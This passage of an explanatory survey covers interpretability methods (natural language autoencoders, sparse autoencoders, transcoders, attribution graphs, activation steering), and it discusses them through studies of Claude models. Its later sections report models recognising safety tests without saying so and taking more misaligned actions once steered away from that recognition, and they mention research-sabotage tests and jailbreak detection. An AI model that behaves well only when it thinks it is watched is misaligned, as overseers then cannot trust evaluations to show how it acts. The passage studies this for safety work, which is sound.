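*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does away with the question as well. In this method, developed at Anthropic, one language model (the verbalizer) turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and a second (the reconstructor) tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Both start as copies of the model under study. They are first trained on another model's summaries of text, because otherwise the verbalizer produces nonsense. The researchers then use reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for text that lets the reconstructor rebuild the activation accurately.

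The score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the error from always guessing the average activation. For the four statements in the table, the average activation is (1.5, 2), and always guessing it gives an average squared error of 2.75. A pair of models that reduced the error to 0.825 would score 0.7. The trained autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, compared with about 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries.

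Anthropic used the method while checking its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbalizer's text referred to Russian well before the answer began, and in one case before the prompt mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found examples with prompts translated into English but answers still in the original language.

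They also used it to look for signs that Claude recognised a test without saying so. They marked a transcript as positive if the verbalizer's text for any of 50 randomly chosen tokens referred to an evaluation. In a set of ordinary coding sessions, 4% were positive. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 Claude never mentioned being tested.

### Can the text be trusted?

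Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that the verbalizer, which reads another model's internals, is itself a black box. No one can tell which part of an activation led to which sentence, and its output may also include inferences that were never in the activation. A linear probe can be wrong too, but it outputs only a number, while a verbalizer can produce a detailed and plausible story.

The text contains some made-up details. For one passage about Korean history, it mentioned a historical source that was not in the passage. False claims about the input remained about equally common throughout training, even as the reconstruction improved. The text was more reliable about general themes than about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference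 was too noisy to be used to verify individual claims.

The best reply is that people can test what the text implies without knowing how the verbalizer produced it. If the text reflects Claude's awareness of being tested, more realistic tests should produce fewer references to evaluations. The researchers rewrote eleven evaluations to look like ordinary requests, and the rate of these references fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though some differences were within the noise. But a verbalizer that could recognise evaluations from Claude's activations would pass this check even if Claude had noticed nothing. The researchers think this is less likely because the verbalizer receives only one activation at a time, but they call that speculation.

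Interventions provide more convincing evidence. Claude was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the verbalizer's text suggested that Claude planned to end the second with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the text to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to Claude's activations. With a large enough change, Claude stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though the edit succeeded only about half the time. This supports a causal link between what the text described and the rhyme in the conditions tested, but it doesn't show that everything else the verbalizer writes is accurate.

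### Where the definitions put these methods

All these methods use a model's internals, so they are mechanistic in the broad technical sense that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe. Nanda's definition in the interview is slightly narrower because it requires using the internals to understand the model. It covers a probe used to learn something about BERT, but perhaps not the Gemini filter, which is used to make decisions about prompts.

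A probe alone does not count as interpretability in the narrow technical sense, because it involves no causal claim. Elazar and colleagues' experiment does count, because it measures what happens to BERT's predictions after the removal. The 2024 workshop's definition excludes even that experiment, because learning that BERT uses part of speech does not reveal the algorithm that uses it. Both definitions apply to text decoders as they do to probes. Their output alone is not causal evidence, but an experiment like the one with the mouse is.

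Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use "mechanistic" in yet another sense. They call linear probes and sparse autoencoders mechanistic because these apply simple operations to activations, and they call their own verbalizer non-mechanistic. Here the word describes how transparent the tool is, regardless of what it shows about the model. A linear probe therefore counts as mechanistic even without an intervention, but it is unclear whether the probes in Gemini do, because they contain small neural networks.

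## Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a long list of directions from a model's activations, and researchers work out afterwards what each direction represents. With a probe, they have to decide what to look for before training. A transcoder has almost the same design as an SAE, but it learns to imitate one of the model's calculations instead of describing activations at one point in the model.

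Davies and Khakzar distinguish semantic interpretation, which studies the properties a model represents, from algorithmic interpretation, which studies the operations it performs on those representations. They class SAEs as semantic. Transcoders are used for algorithmic interpretation, so a definition of mechanistic interpretability that requires identifying an algorithm might include transcoders but not SAEs.

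### A dictionary with four entries

SAEs are a form of dictionary learning, a technique from signal processing that describes each signal as a combination of a few entries from a long list. The encoder computes how strongly each entry is present, and the decoder adds the entries back together:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations, f has one number for each entry, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. Each column of W_dec is the direction for one entry. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) call these learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the features the model itself may represent. There are many more latents than activations, because researchers expect models to store features in superposition.

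The rule σ sets most of f to zero. In the SAEs that McDougall and colleagues trained, it zeroes every value below a learned threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. In the second, ‖f‖₀ is the number of active latents and λ is the penalty for each one. Because this number changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient, so gradient descent has to use an approximation. The first SAEs for language models, in 2023, used an ordinary ReLU and penalised the sum of the values in f instead. This made them easier to train but also shrank the values of latents that should be active.

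Suppose a layer has two activations and stores four features in opposed pairs, as one of Elhage and colleagues' small networks did. The activation vector for some passage of text is x = (2.64, 1.48). The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, there are no biases, and the threshold is 0.5. The labels are made up.

| Latent | Direction | Weighted sum | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | (0.8, 0.6) | 3 | 3 |
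| Cooking | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.4 | 0 |
| Tax | (−0.8, −0.6) | −3 | 0 |
| San Francisco | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.4 | 0 |

The SAE represents the pair (2.64, 1.48) as "bridges" with strength 3, which is easier to interpret than either number alone. The decoder returns 3 × (0.8, 0.6) = (2.4, 1.8), which has a squared error of 0.16. If λ is 0.5, the loss is 0.16 + 0.5 = 0.66.

With a threshold of 0.3, the SAE would also have kept San Francisco at 0.4. The reconstruction would then be perfect, but the two active latents would bring the loss to 1. If λ were only 0.1, keeping both latents would give a lower loss, 0.2 instead of 0.26. A high penalty therefore favors discarding weak signals. If the model later uses the San Francisco signal, somebody who looks only at f will miss it.

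### Labels and their tests

An SAE's latents are unlabeled, so for each one researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly, and a person or a language model suggests what the passages have in common. With a million latents, only a language model can label them all.

McDougall and colleagues test a label by having a language model use it to predict which passages activate the latent, much as Huang and colleagues tested their descriptions of concepts. They find that latents that are active less often tend to have more accurate labels. To measure what the SAE loses, they replace the real activations with its reconstruction while the model is running and check how much worse the model predicts the next token. They acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality.

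Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that an average score for labels can mislead. An SAE could have 10,000 latents, of which 9,000 each respond to one rare pair of words, while the other 1,000 are unreadable and do nearly all the reconstruction. Its average score would be high, even though most of the latents active on almost any text would be unreadable. The researchers therefore give more weight to latents that are active more often.

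Davies and Khakzar add that SAEs shift the work of labelling rather than remove it. Researchers can label examples for training probes once and reuse them for any model, but every new SAE needs new labels. If one language model writes the labels and another checks them, their mistakes may also compound.

### From the Golden Gate Bridge to jailbreaks

In 2023, Anthropic researchers published *Towards Monosemanticity*, one of the first studies to apply SAEs to a language model. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported training SAEs with up to 34 million latents on a far more capable model. Davies and Khakzar describe the best-known of these latents, which was strongly active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and on pictures of the bridge. It was weakly active on other famous bridges and other tourist sights in San Francisco. When Templeton's team strengthened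 the latent, the model mentioned the bridge in its answers to many unrelated questions.

The intervention shows that the latent affects what the model writes. Davies and Khakzar caution that other latents might affect the same answers just as much, and that strengthening a latent can disturb properties it isn't supposed to represent. They also wonder how many of the millions of other latents are as easy to interpret as this one.

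DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping to find a readable description of any activation. For a long time the team measured its progress by how far it could reduce reconstruction error for a given number of active latents. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls this a tactical mistake, because nobody knew how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful.

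Smith and colleagues therefore tested SAEs on the practical task of detecting harmful requests, including those disguised with a jailbreak. They expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that can use only a few readable concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples than an ordinary linear probe, which can use every activation.

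The researchers used a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and trained probes on 4,046 prompts, including harmful ones that used any of four jailbreaks. The test set had 3,850 prompts from other datasets and used two new jailbreaks. To make the task harder, they also built harmless requests around harmful texts. For example, a training prompt might ask only how many words the text contained, and a test prompt might ask for the text in capitals.

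| Probe | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | AUROC of 1.0 | AUROC of 0.999 |
| A single SAE latent | Much worse, even on the training examples | Worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 SAE latents | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | 0.002 below the linear probe | 0.048 below the linear probe |

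The comparison gave SAEs almost no room to come out ahead, since no method can noticeably improve on 0.999. But Smith and colleagues would have counted coming close as a success. They also trained the SAEs further on chat conversations, in case the originals had seen too few, but this closed only about half the gap.

The last row of the table is the most informative because that probe could use the whole reconstruction rather than only a few latents. It still did worse on unfamiliar prompts, so the SAE had discarded something relevant, like the San Francisco signal in the small example. The loss barely affected the probe's performance on familiar prompts, perhaps because it could compensate with patterns that did not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

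Afterwards, the researchers were less sure that even a perfect SAE should have performed best. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. An accidental pattern may also have a latent as clean as any other, in which case a sparse probe could use it as easily as a relevant one. The result is therefore good evidence that these SAEs were the wrong tool for this task, but weaker evidence about whether their latents correspond to anything in the model.

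Kantamneni and colleagues tested a wider range of datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. SAE probes sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods did not consistently improve performance. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* limits this verdict to current SAEs and says it is reasonable to keep working on better ones. SAEs also did poorly at removing particular knowledge from a model (unlearning). The few clear successes Smith and colleagues found for SAEs mostly involved simple concepts, such as whether text is a regular expression (a search pattern used in programming).

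### Discoveries nobody was looking for

SAEs did better when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. While preparing their experiment, Smith and colleagues at DeepMind noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences, which also helped the linear probe that later beat the SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets by simpler means, but Smith and colleagues doubted they would have noticed theirs using only linear probes.

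Researchers studying why language models make things up also found latents that were active when the model knew facts about a person or thing, and others that were active when it did not. Changing these latents could make the model invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance, or claim ignorance about simple questions. These effects are stronger evidence than a plausible label, because the researchers found the latents without using information about whether the model would answer.

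Google DeepMind's team concluded that SAEs are good at finding unexpected things, but that anyone who already has a concept in mind should build a dataset for it. The team cut back its basic research on SAEs as part of a wider change of strategy.

### "Representations not mechanisms"

In a footnote, the same team says that SAEs have "far too much approximation error" to count as reverse engineering and are "about representations not mechanisms". Better SAEs could reduce the error, but even a perfect SAE would not show the mechanisms. In the small example, it would give values of 3 for bridges and 0.4 for San Francisco, without showing which earlier calculation produced the 3 or what later layers do with it.

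The evidence for the first complaint is that larger SAEs find new concepts in what smaller ones left as error, so the error contains real information and is not just interference between overlapping directions. Larger SAEs also tend to split a broad latent into several narrower ones. This makes it hard to say that any particular dictionary lists the model's own concepts, and the DeepMind researchers doubt that a single true list exists.

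Despite these complaints, Google DeepMind counts SAEs as mechanistic interpretability. It defines the field as using a model's internals to understand or explain its behaviour, and cites SAEs as work that a narrower definition would wrongly leave out.

One could defend SAEs as part of reverse engineering by using the three steps of Sharkey and colleagues (decompose, describe, validate). An SAE helps with the first step, so on this view it shouldn't be expected to provide a mechanism on its own. The Fourier transform also helped decompose the network that adds, but it didn't explain the network until Nanda and colleagues worked out how the frequencies combined.

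A defender could also say that approximation error makes an account of a model incomplete but doesn't make the part it covers false. If changing a latent has the predicted effect on the model's answers, that is evidence about the latent even if the dictionary missed much of the activation. But the error does matter for claims that something is absent. Nobody can use an SAE to show that a model has no representation of deception, because the representation might be in the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

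### Replacing a layer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe their goal as reverse engineering but admit that their tools, transcoders, capture the model only partly. Transcoders address the second complaint by approximating a calculation.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain why SAEs make it hard to follow a calculation through an MLP. When one SAE describes the activations before the MLP and another describes those after it, a latent in the first affects many hidden units, each of which responds nonlinearly, and a latent in the second combines the outputs of many units. How much one latent affects the other therefore depends on the rest of the input. Researchers get either an enormous circuit or one that may hold only for the example they studied.

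A transcoder replaces the MLP with a wider one in which few units are active at a time. Its equations look like those of an SAE:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec

Unlike an SAE, which reconstructs its own input, a transcoder takes the MLP's input x and predicts the MLP's output. The training error is ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖², where ŷ is the transcoder's prediction.

When transcoders replace the MLPs in several layers, each latent adds a multiple of a fixed direction to the residual stream, and latents in later layers read the residual stream with fixed weights. The benefit is that the direct effect of one latent on another is a simple product if researchers also hold the attention proportions constant.

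For example, a "Texas" latent in an early layer might be active at strength 3 and write in the direction (0.8, 0.6). If an "Austin" latent in a later layer reads with weights (1, 0.5), "Texas" adds 3 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 3 × 1.1 = 3.3 to its input. If everything else in the residual stream adds −0.3, the total is 3, and almost all the support for "Austin" comes from "Texas". The factor of 1.1 depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt where both latents are active at the same position (leaving aside a rescaling step).

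A transcoder can still reproduce a network's outputs while misrepresenting how the network computes them. The small networks A and B both return the larger of two non-negative numbers. A transcoder trained on A's inputs and outputs could end up with B's units, because they fit the data as well as A's do. If the first number were usually larger, a penalty on active units would even favour B, because B has one active unit in those cases and A has two.

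### Attribution graphs

Models often build up a feature over several layers. A separate transcoder for each layer would represent that feature as a chain of near-identical latents, which makes the path hard to follow. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads the input to one layer's MLP but can contribute to the output of that MLP and every later one, so a single latent can replace the chain. When McDougall and colleagues compared the two designs on a small Gemma 3 model, the cross-layer version needed fewer latents to account for the same share of the influence on an answer.

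Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the full method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), where they tested it on a language model with 18 layers. To trace how a model answers a particular prompt, researchers go through these steps:

1. They run the model on the prompt and record how much attention it gives to each token. From then on they treat these proportions as fixed.
2. They replace the MLPs with the cross-layer transcoder. Wherever its output differs from the real MLP's, they add the difference back as an "error node", so that the replacement gives exactly the same answer as the model on this prompt.
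3. They calculate how much each token, active latent and error node directly adds to every later latent and to the scores for possible answers.
4. They remove the parts that hardly affect the answer and group latents with related meanings by hand.

The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of which latents contribute to which others in producing the answer. Its links describe the replacement model, so researchers treat the graph as a hypothesis about the original model.

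### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents to apply the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. The model completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It might have first identified the state as Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in its training data.

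In the graph, latents for Dallas support latents for Texas. Latents for the word "capital" support another group that makes the model more likely to name a capital city. This group and the Texas latents both support latents that favour the word "Austin". The model therefore seems to have taken both steps, although Lindsey and colleagues found that it also used a shortcut.

They tested this on the real model by suppressing one group of latents at a time. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas and Austin groups but hardly affected the group for naming a capital, and the model answered with the capital of some other state. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened the group for naming a capital and left Texas largely unchanged. When they suppressed the group for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

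They then made a second graph, for a prompt about the state containing Oakland, and found California latents in place of the Texas ones. When they suppressed the Texas latents on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". For places that are not American states, they sometimes needed a much stronger intervention to change the answer, which suggests that the model's usual method fits such places less well.

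The swap is better evidence than the changes in other latents. When Lindsey and colleagues alter a latent, they hold the activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects before that layer must match the graph, and that match is not evidence that the graph is correct. Effects in later layers can differ from the prediction, and the model's answer does not depend on how anyone has labelled the latents. The researchers also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

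In another graph, for the couplet about the rabbit, latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. This surprised the researchers, who had assumed that the model picks a rhyming word only when it reaches the end of a line. Changing these latents at the line break affected the last word, but making the same change at other positions did not. The researchers found latents for planned words in about half of the poems they studied.

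### Gaps in the graphs

Lindsey and colleagues roughly judged that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that their published examples are successes and that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Another team might use a different standard for insight and arrive at a different fraction of prompts.

Some of what is missing is in the error nodes, which make the graph's totals add up but which nobody can interpret. The LessWrong post *what is the functional role of sae errors* reports that these nodes often carry a considerable share of the causal influence, especially for complex or unusual prompts. A graph can therefore look complete when much of the answer came from calculations that the transcoder did not capture.

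The graph doesn't explain attention either, because the researchers copy the attention proportions from the model. It can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why the model attended to "Dallas".

Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent a model's circuit. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in a small model whose true circuit was known. The transcoder could represent a multi-step calculation as a sum of one-step paths that gave the same results, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this, much as they can favour network B over network A. There is also preliminary evidence from real language models, where single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes produce very different circuits for the same behaviour.

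For the Dallas prompt, such a mistake would make Dallas appear to lead straight to Austin even if the model had gone through Texas. A mistake that hides the Texas step probably can't explain why the graph shows it, and the successful swap with California makes the step more credible. The direct path from Dallas to Austin is less certain, because a transcoder that merges steps could have exaggerated its importance.

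### Interpreting representations and interpreting algorithms

An SAE can show that a direction in the activations corresponds to some property, and interventions can show that the direction affects the model's behaviour. Both are findings of semantic interpretation, and they can be useful even if they don't identify the algorithm the model uses, as in the case of the question-mark latent.

An attribution graph that passes its tests goes further, because it shows that one representation helps produce another in computing an answer. This is algorithmic interpretation, but it usually covers one prompt at a time and leaves parts of the calculation unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts. The Dallas graph would fail the strict standard for a recovered algorithm, which requires an unbroken chain of causes from input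 to output.

The method has nevertheless removed one limitation that Davies and Khakzar described in 2024. As far as they knew, everyone who had found a circuit in a full-sized language model had first needed to specify the algorithm they were looking for. Researchers can now make a graph without specifying an algorithm, and in the rhyming case the graph contradicted what they had expected. They still have to interpret the latents and group them by hand, so their expectations can influence the result.

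The DeepMind team might not consider the difference between the two tools important. It thinks its lessons from SAEs probably apply to transcoders too, since it has found that they have similar strengths and weaknesses. It lists the discovery of planning among the successes of SAEs, while noting that the tool was technically a cross-layer transcoder. People who judge methods by their results on chosen tasks have little reason to care whether a useful discovery concerns a representation or an algorithm.

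### Gemma Scope 2

Other groups have since adopted attribution graphs. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode worked together to replicate and extend the original results. An open-source program called *circuit-tracer* lets anyone with suitable transcoders compute a graph and test it by changing the latents.

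Training transcoders takes a lot of compute, so few outsiders could have used the program on a large model without help. On 19 December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released a large set of them under the name Gemma Scope 2. It covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each before and after its training as a chat assistant. Every layer has SAEs at three points and transcoders for its MLP. The dictionaries have between about 16,000 and a million latents, with a training target of 10 to 150 active at a time.

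Each transcoder comes in two versions, one of which has an extra connection that handles the linear part of the MLP's calculation, so the latents only need to represent the rest. McDougall and colleagues found that the extra connection reduced the error in their tests. Full cross-layer transcoders are available only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, because the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. Someone studying the largest model therefore has to use single-layer transcoders or a related tool that covers four layers at once.

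Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends SAEs for finding latents connected to a particular trait and transcoders with the extra connection for tracing circuits, which follows the division between representations and algorithms. The team still put little effort into basic research on SAEs and offered the release as a tool for others.

McDougall and colleagues also list problems they would like others to solve with it. One is to find tasks on which SAEs can compete fairly with simple methods. Another is to work out how a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters does addition, and whether its algorithm resembles the one Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude.

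## Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers used activation steering to find out how the model would behave in safety tests if it did not recognise them as tests. Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations, whereas probes, SAEs and transcoders mostly help people find out what a model represents or computes. Steering is therefore harder to count as interpretability for anyone who thinks interpretability has to produce understanding.

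### Adding a vector

Steering adds a vector to the activations at a chosen layer while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations for one token, v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the activations towards a concept and a negative one pushes them away from it, without changing the model's weights.

To get v, researchers can run the model on two prompts that differ in the concept and subtract one set of activations from the other. One of Anthropic's pairs was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Suppose a layer has only two activations, which are (5, 2) at the end of the first prompt and (2, 1) at the end of the second. Then v = (3, 1). Suppose also that the later layers treat a scenario as fictional if the first activation is above 2, and write coherent text only if the second is above 0.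 For a new prompt with h = (4, 3), steering gives:

| α | h′ | Treats the scenario as | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 3) | Fictional | Coherent |
| −0.5 | (2.5, 2.5) | Fictional | Coherent |
| −1 | (1, 2) | Real | Coherent |
| −4 | (−8, −1) | Real | Garbled |

Steering at a strength of −0.5 has no meaningful effect, and at −4 it ruins the text. The second component of v causes the damage, and it is present because replacing "fictional" with "real" changes the activations in more than one way.

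Averaging the differences over many pairs of prompts cancels some of these accidental changes. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) studies this method, called contrastive activation addition. Even so, steering works much better for some concepts than for others. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) found that it tends to work better when the activations for the two sets of examples are clearly separated.

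Representation engineering also uses steering to control models. Zou and colleagues took the differences between pairs of activations and used the direction along which those differences varied most.

### The audit

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 artificial scenarios that gave the model a motive and an opportunity to do something unethical. The model took no misaligned action in any of them, but in more than 80% it wrote that the situation looked like a test. The scenarios closely resembled some that Anthropic had used in training. The result might therefore show only how the model behaves when it recognises a test.

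The researchers could have scored just the runs in which the model didn't mention a test, but that would be enough only if the model always mentions a test when it recognises one.

Researchers first used a sparse autoencoder to compare the finished model with an earlier version from the same training run. On several test sets, the latents whose activity grew most included those for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text. For the 100 scenarios, they measured activity only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about tests could not explain the growth.

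They then chose 14 vectors. Four were SAE latents from this comparison, six were other latents that seemed related (one was labeled "living in a simulation or dream"), and four were differences between pairs of prompts. They pushed the activations away from one vector at a time, at every token, and adjusted the strength by trial and error to get a large effect without much loss of coherence. They used a classifier to remove garbled transcripts.

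| Test | Unsteered runs that mention a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 artificial scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the 100 scenarios, every vector made the model mention tests less often. Most vectors either left the rate of misaligned actions at zero or raised it to between 1% and 5%, and the highest rate was 8% or 9%. Google DeepMind reports the result as a misalignment rate of "roughly 8%" that the tests had been missing. That figure is the highest of 14 results on one set of prompts, so it may be partly due to chance, and it does not estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

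The older Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions in about 11% of the same scenarios and in over 40% of the research sabotage tests. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests accounted for part, but not all, of the new model's improvement. The financial crimes tests support this, since the new model seldom mentioned being tested in them and behaved well with or without steering. The earlier version from the same training run reacted more strongly to steering, and with some vectors it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4. Later training therefore seems to have improved the model in ways that steering did not undo.

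The researchers also steered the model during longer conversations with an AI auditor, using 50 of the auditor's prompts. Several vectors increased concerning behaviour, mostly by making the model go along with harmful instructions rather than pursue harmful aims of its own.

Google DeepMind describes the unsteered model as deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass the test. Anthropic found no evidence of such a strategy and suggests that recognising a test may just make ethical principles more salient to the model. The measured rates are compatible with either explanation.

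### Other explanations for the result

Anthropic steered with ten random SAE latents, at the same strength as the chosen ones, to check whether any sufficiently strong steering makes the model misbehave. The random latents reduced mentions of tests by less and produced no misaligned actions, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the chosen latents' effects.

The random-vector control has limits. Vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so Luo and colleagues prefer to match vectors by how much they change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts. They also point out that in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the steering vector. Outperforming random directions therefore shows only that the steering vector has more effect than an unrelated one.

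They tried a harder control on Qwen3-14B, a language model from Alibaba, with a vector intended to make it less sycophantic. They kept the original pairs of prompts but chose at random which prompt in each pair to subtract from the other, then averaged the differences again. None of 320 random directions matched the original vector's average effect, but four of 320 shuffled vectors exceeded it, so the original vector failed the strict threshold they had set in advance. All four pointed in nearly the same direction as the original, though, so the shuffling had not removed the concept from them. Random directions are therefore too weak a control, and shuffled vectors may be unreliable because some still contain the concept being tested.

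The main confounder is that a vector for recognising tests may also encode concepts that affect behaviour directly. Suppose the second activation in the small example measured caution about doing harm instead of coherence. At α = −1, the model would stop treating the scenario as fictional but would also lose a third of its caution, and that loss might be what made it misbehave.

Anthropic could not rule this out but thought it unlikely, because its pairs of prompts do not mention good or bad behaviour and the text that activates the chosen latents does not seem to concern ethics. Google DeepMind also doubts that it happened but calls it an important confounder to check for. The prompts' lack of ethical content is only indirect evidence about the activations, because a model might well have learned to associate fiction with looser rules.

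Other researchers have found steering vectors that capture more than intended. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines models asked whether one statement contradicts another. When the models missed a contradiction, they almost always answered "entailment", so a vector computed from successes and failures captured a preference for one answer word over the other. Anthropic's pairs avoid that problem because they contain no answers. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that a vector built from a narrow task can cause misbehaviour well outside that task.

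Anthropic also looked for the same link without steering, using ten responses from the earlier version of the model to each of the 100 scenarios. Among responses that did not mention a test, the activity of the four latents from the SAE comparison predicted which responses were misaligned slightly better than chance. This makes it more likely that the latents matter without steering, but they explain little of the variation.

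Steering may stop a model from mentioning tests without stopping it from recognising them. When Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, it also used an "activation oracle", another kind of text decoder, to interpret the activations. Steering almost eliminated the model's remarks about being tested, but the decoder's output still showed signs of recognition fairly often. If the same was true of Sonnet 4.5, the steered results may not show how the model behaves when it takes a scenario to be real. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more than earlier models did, though Anthropic has seen only modest effects on behaviour so far.

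### Steering compared with prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with other ways of controlling a model. The task was to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to ordinary instructions. The study used 500 concepts and two sizes of Gemma 2. A language model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score lowers the overall score more than it would lower an ordinary average. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three gives 0.

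They also measured how well most of the methods could detect a concept in text.

| Method | What it does | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks for the concept in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | Trains all the weights further | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Trains a small addition to the weights | – | 0.615 |
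| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | Uses the latent labelled with the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | Uses the probe's weights as the vector | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering the model to produce them. A direction that detects a concept therefore does not necessarily make the model use that concept. With every steering method, the model also became worse at following instructions as the steering strength increased.

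Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs because it relied on poor labels. They relabelled latents by matching each latent's activity to users' tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the best matches. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent. On several of the sites, SAE steering then scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting. The comparison with LoRA is loose because LoRA was scored on the original concepts, and the new ones seem to have been easier, since prompting also scored higher on them.

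These results are evidence against steering as an everyday way to control a model, but weaker evidence against using it in the audit. Asking a model not to recognise a test is harder than asking it to mention a bridge, and telling it that a scenario is real might make it more suspicious. Google DeepMind could not think of another method that it expected to work better than steering in this case. The obvious alternative is to write more convincing tests, but models can detect text that a language model wrote, which rules out most of the easy ways to produce them.

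In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's change of strategy at Google DeepMind, Nanda (2025) stresses that the method that worked was subtracting the activations for a single pair of prompts. According to the post he was presenting, SAEs did not beat this simpler method, despite the effort researchers had put into them. But Anthropic also used SAE latents as steering vectors. In the conversations with the auditor, it singled out two vectors that increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, one from an SAE and one from a pair of prompts. Anthropic had also used the SAE to find which latents to try.

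### A table with four cells

The audit is the opening example in Google DeepMind's post of December 2025, which nevertheless says that the project was not mechanistic interpretability. In the post's definition, "mechanistic" means that the work concerns a model's internals, and "interpretability" means that it concerns understanding or explaining the model's behaviour. Work can have either property without the other:

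| | Used to understand or explain behaviour | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
| White-box methods | Mechanistic interpretability, such as reverse engineering | Model internals, such as steering |
| Black-box methods | Black-box interpretability, such as reading a model's written reasoning | Standard machine learning |

In this table, "model internals" means using weights and activations for something other than understanding. The team calls the name sloppy and invites suggestions for a better one. The team puts the steering of Sonnet 4.5 in this cell because the researchers used the internals mainly for control. The probes that screen requests to Gemini belong there too.

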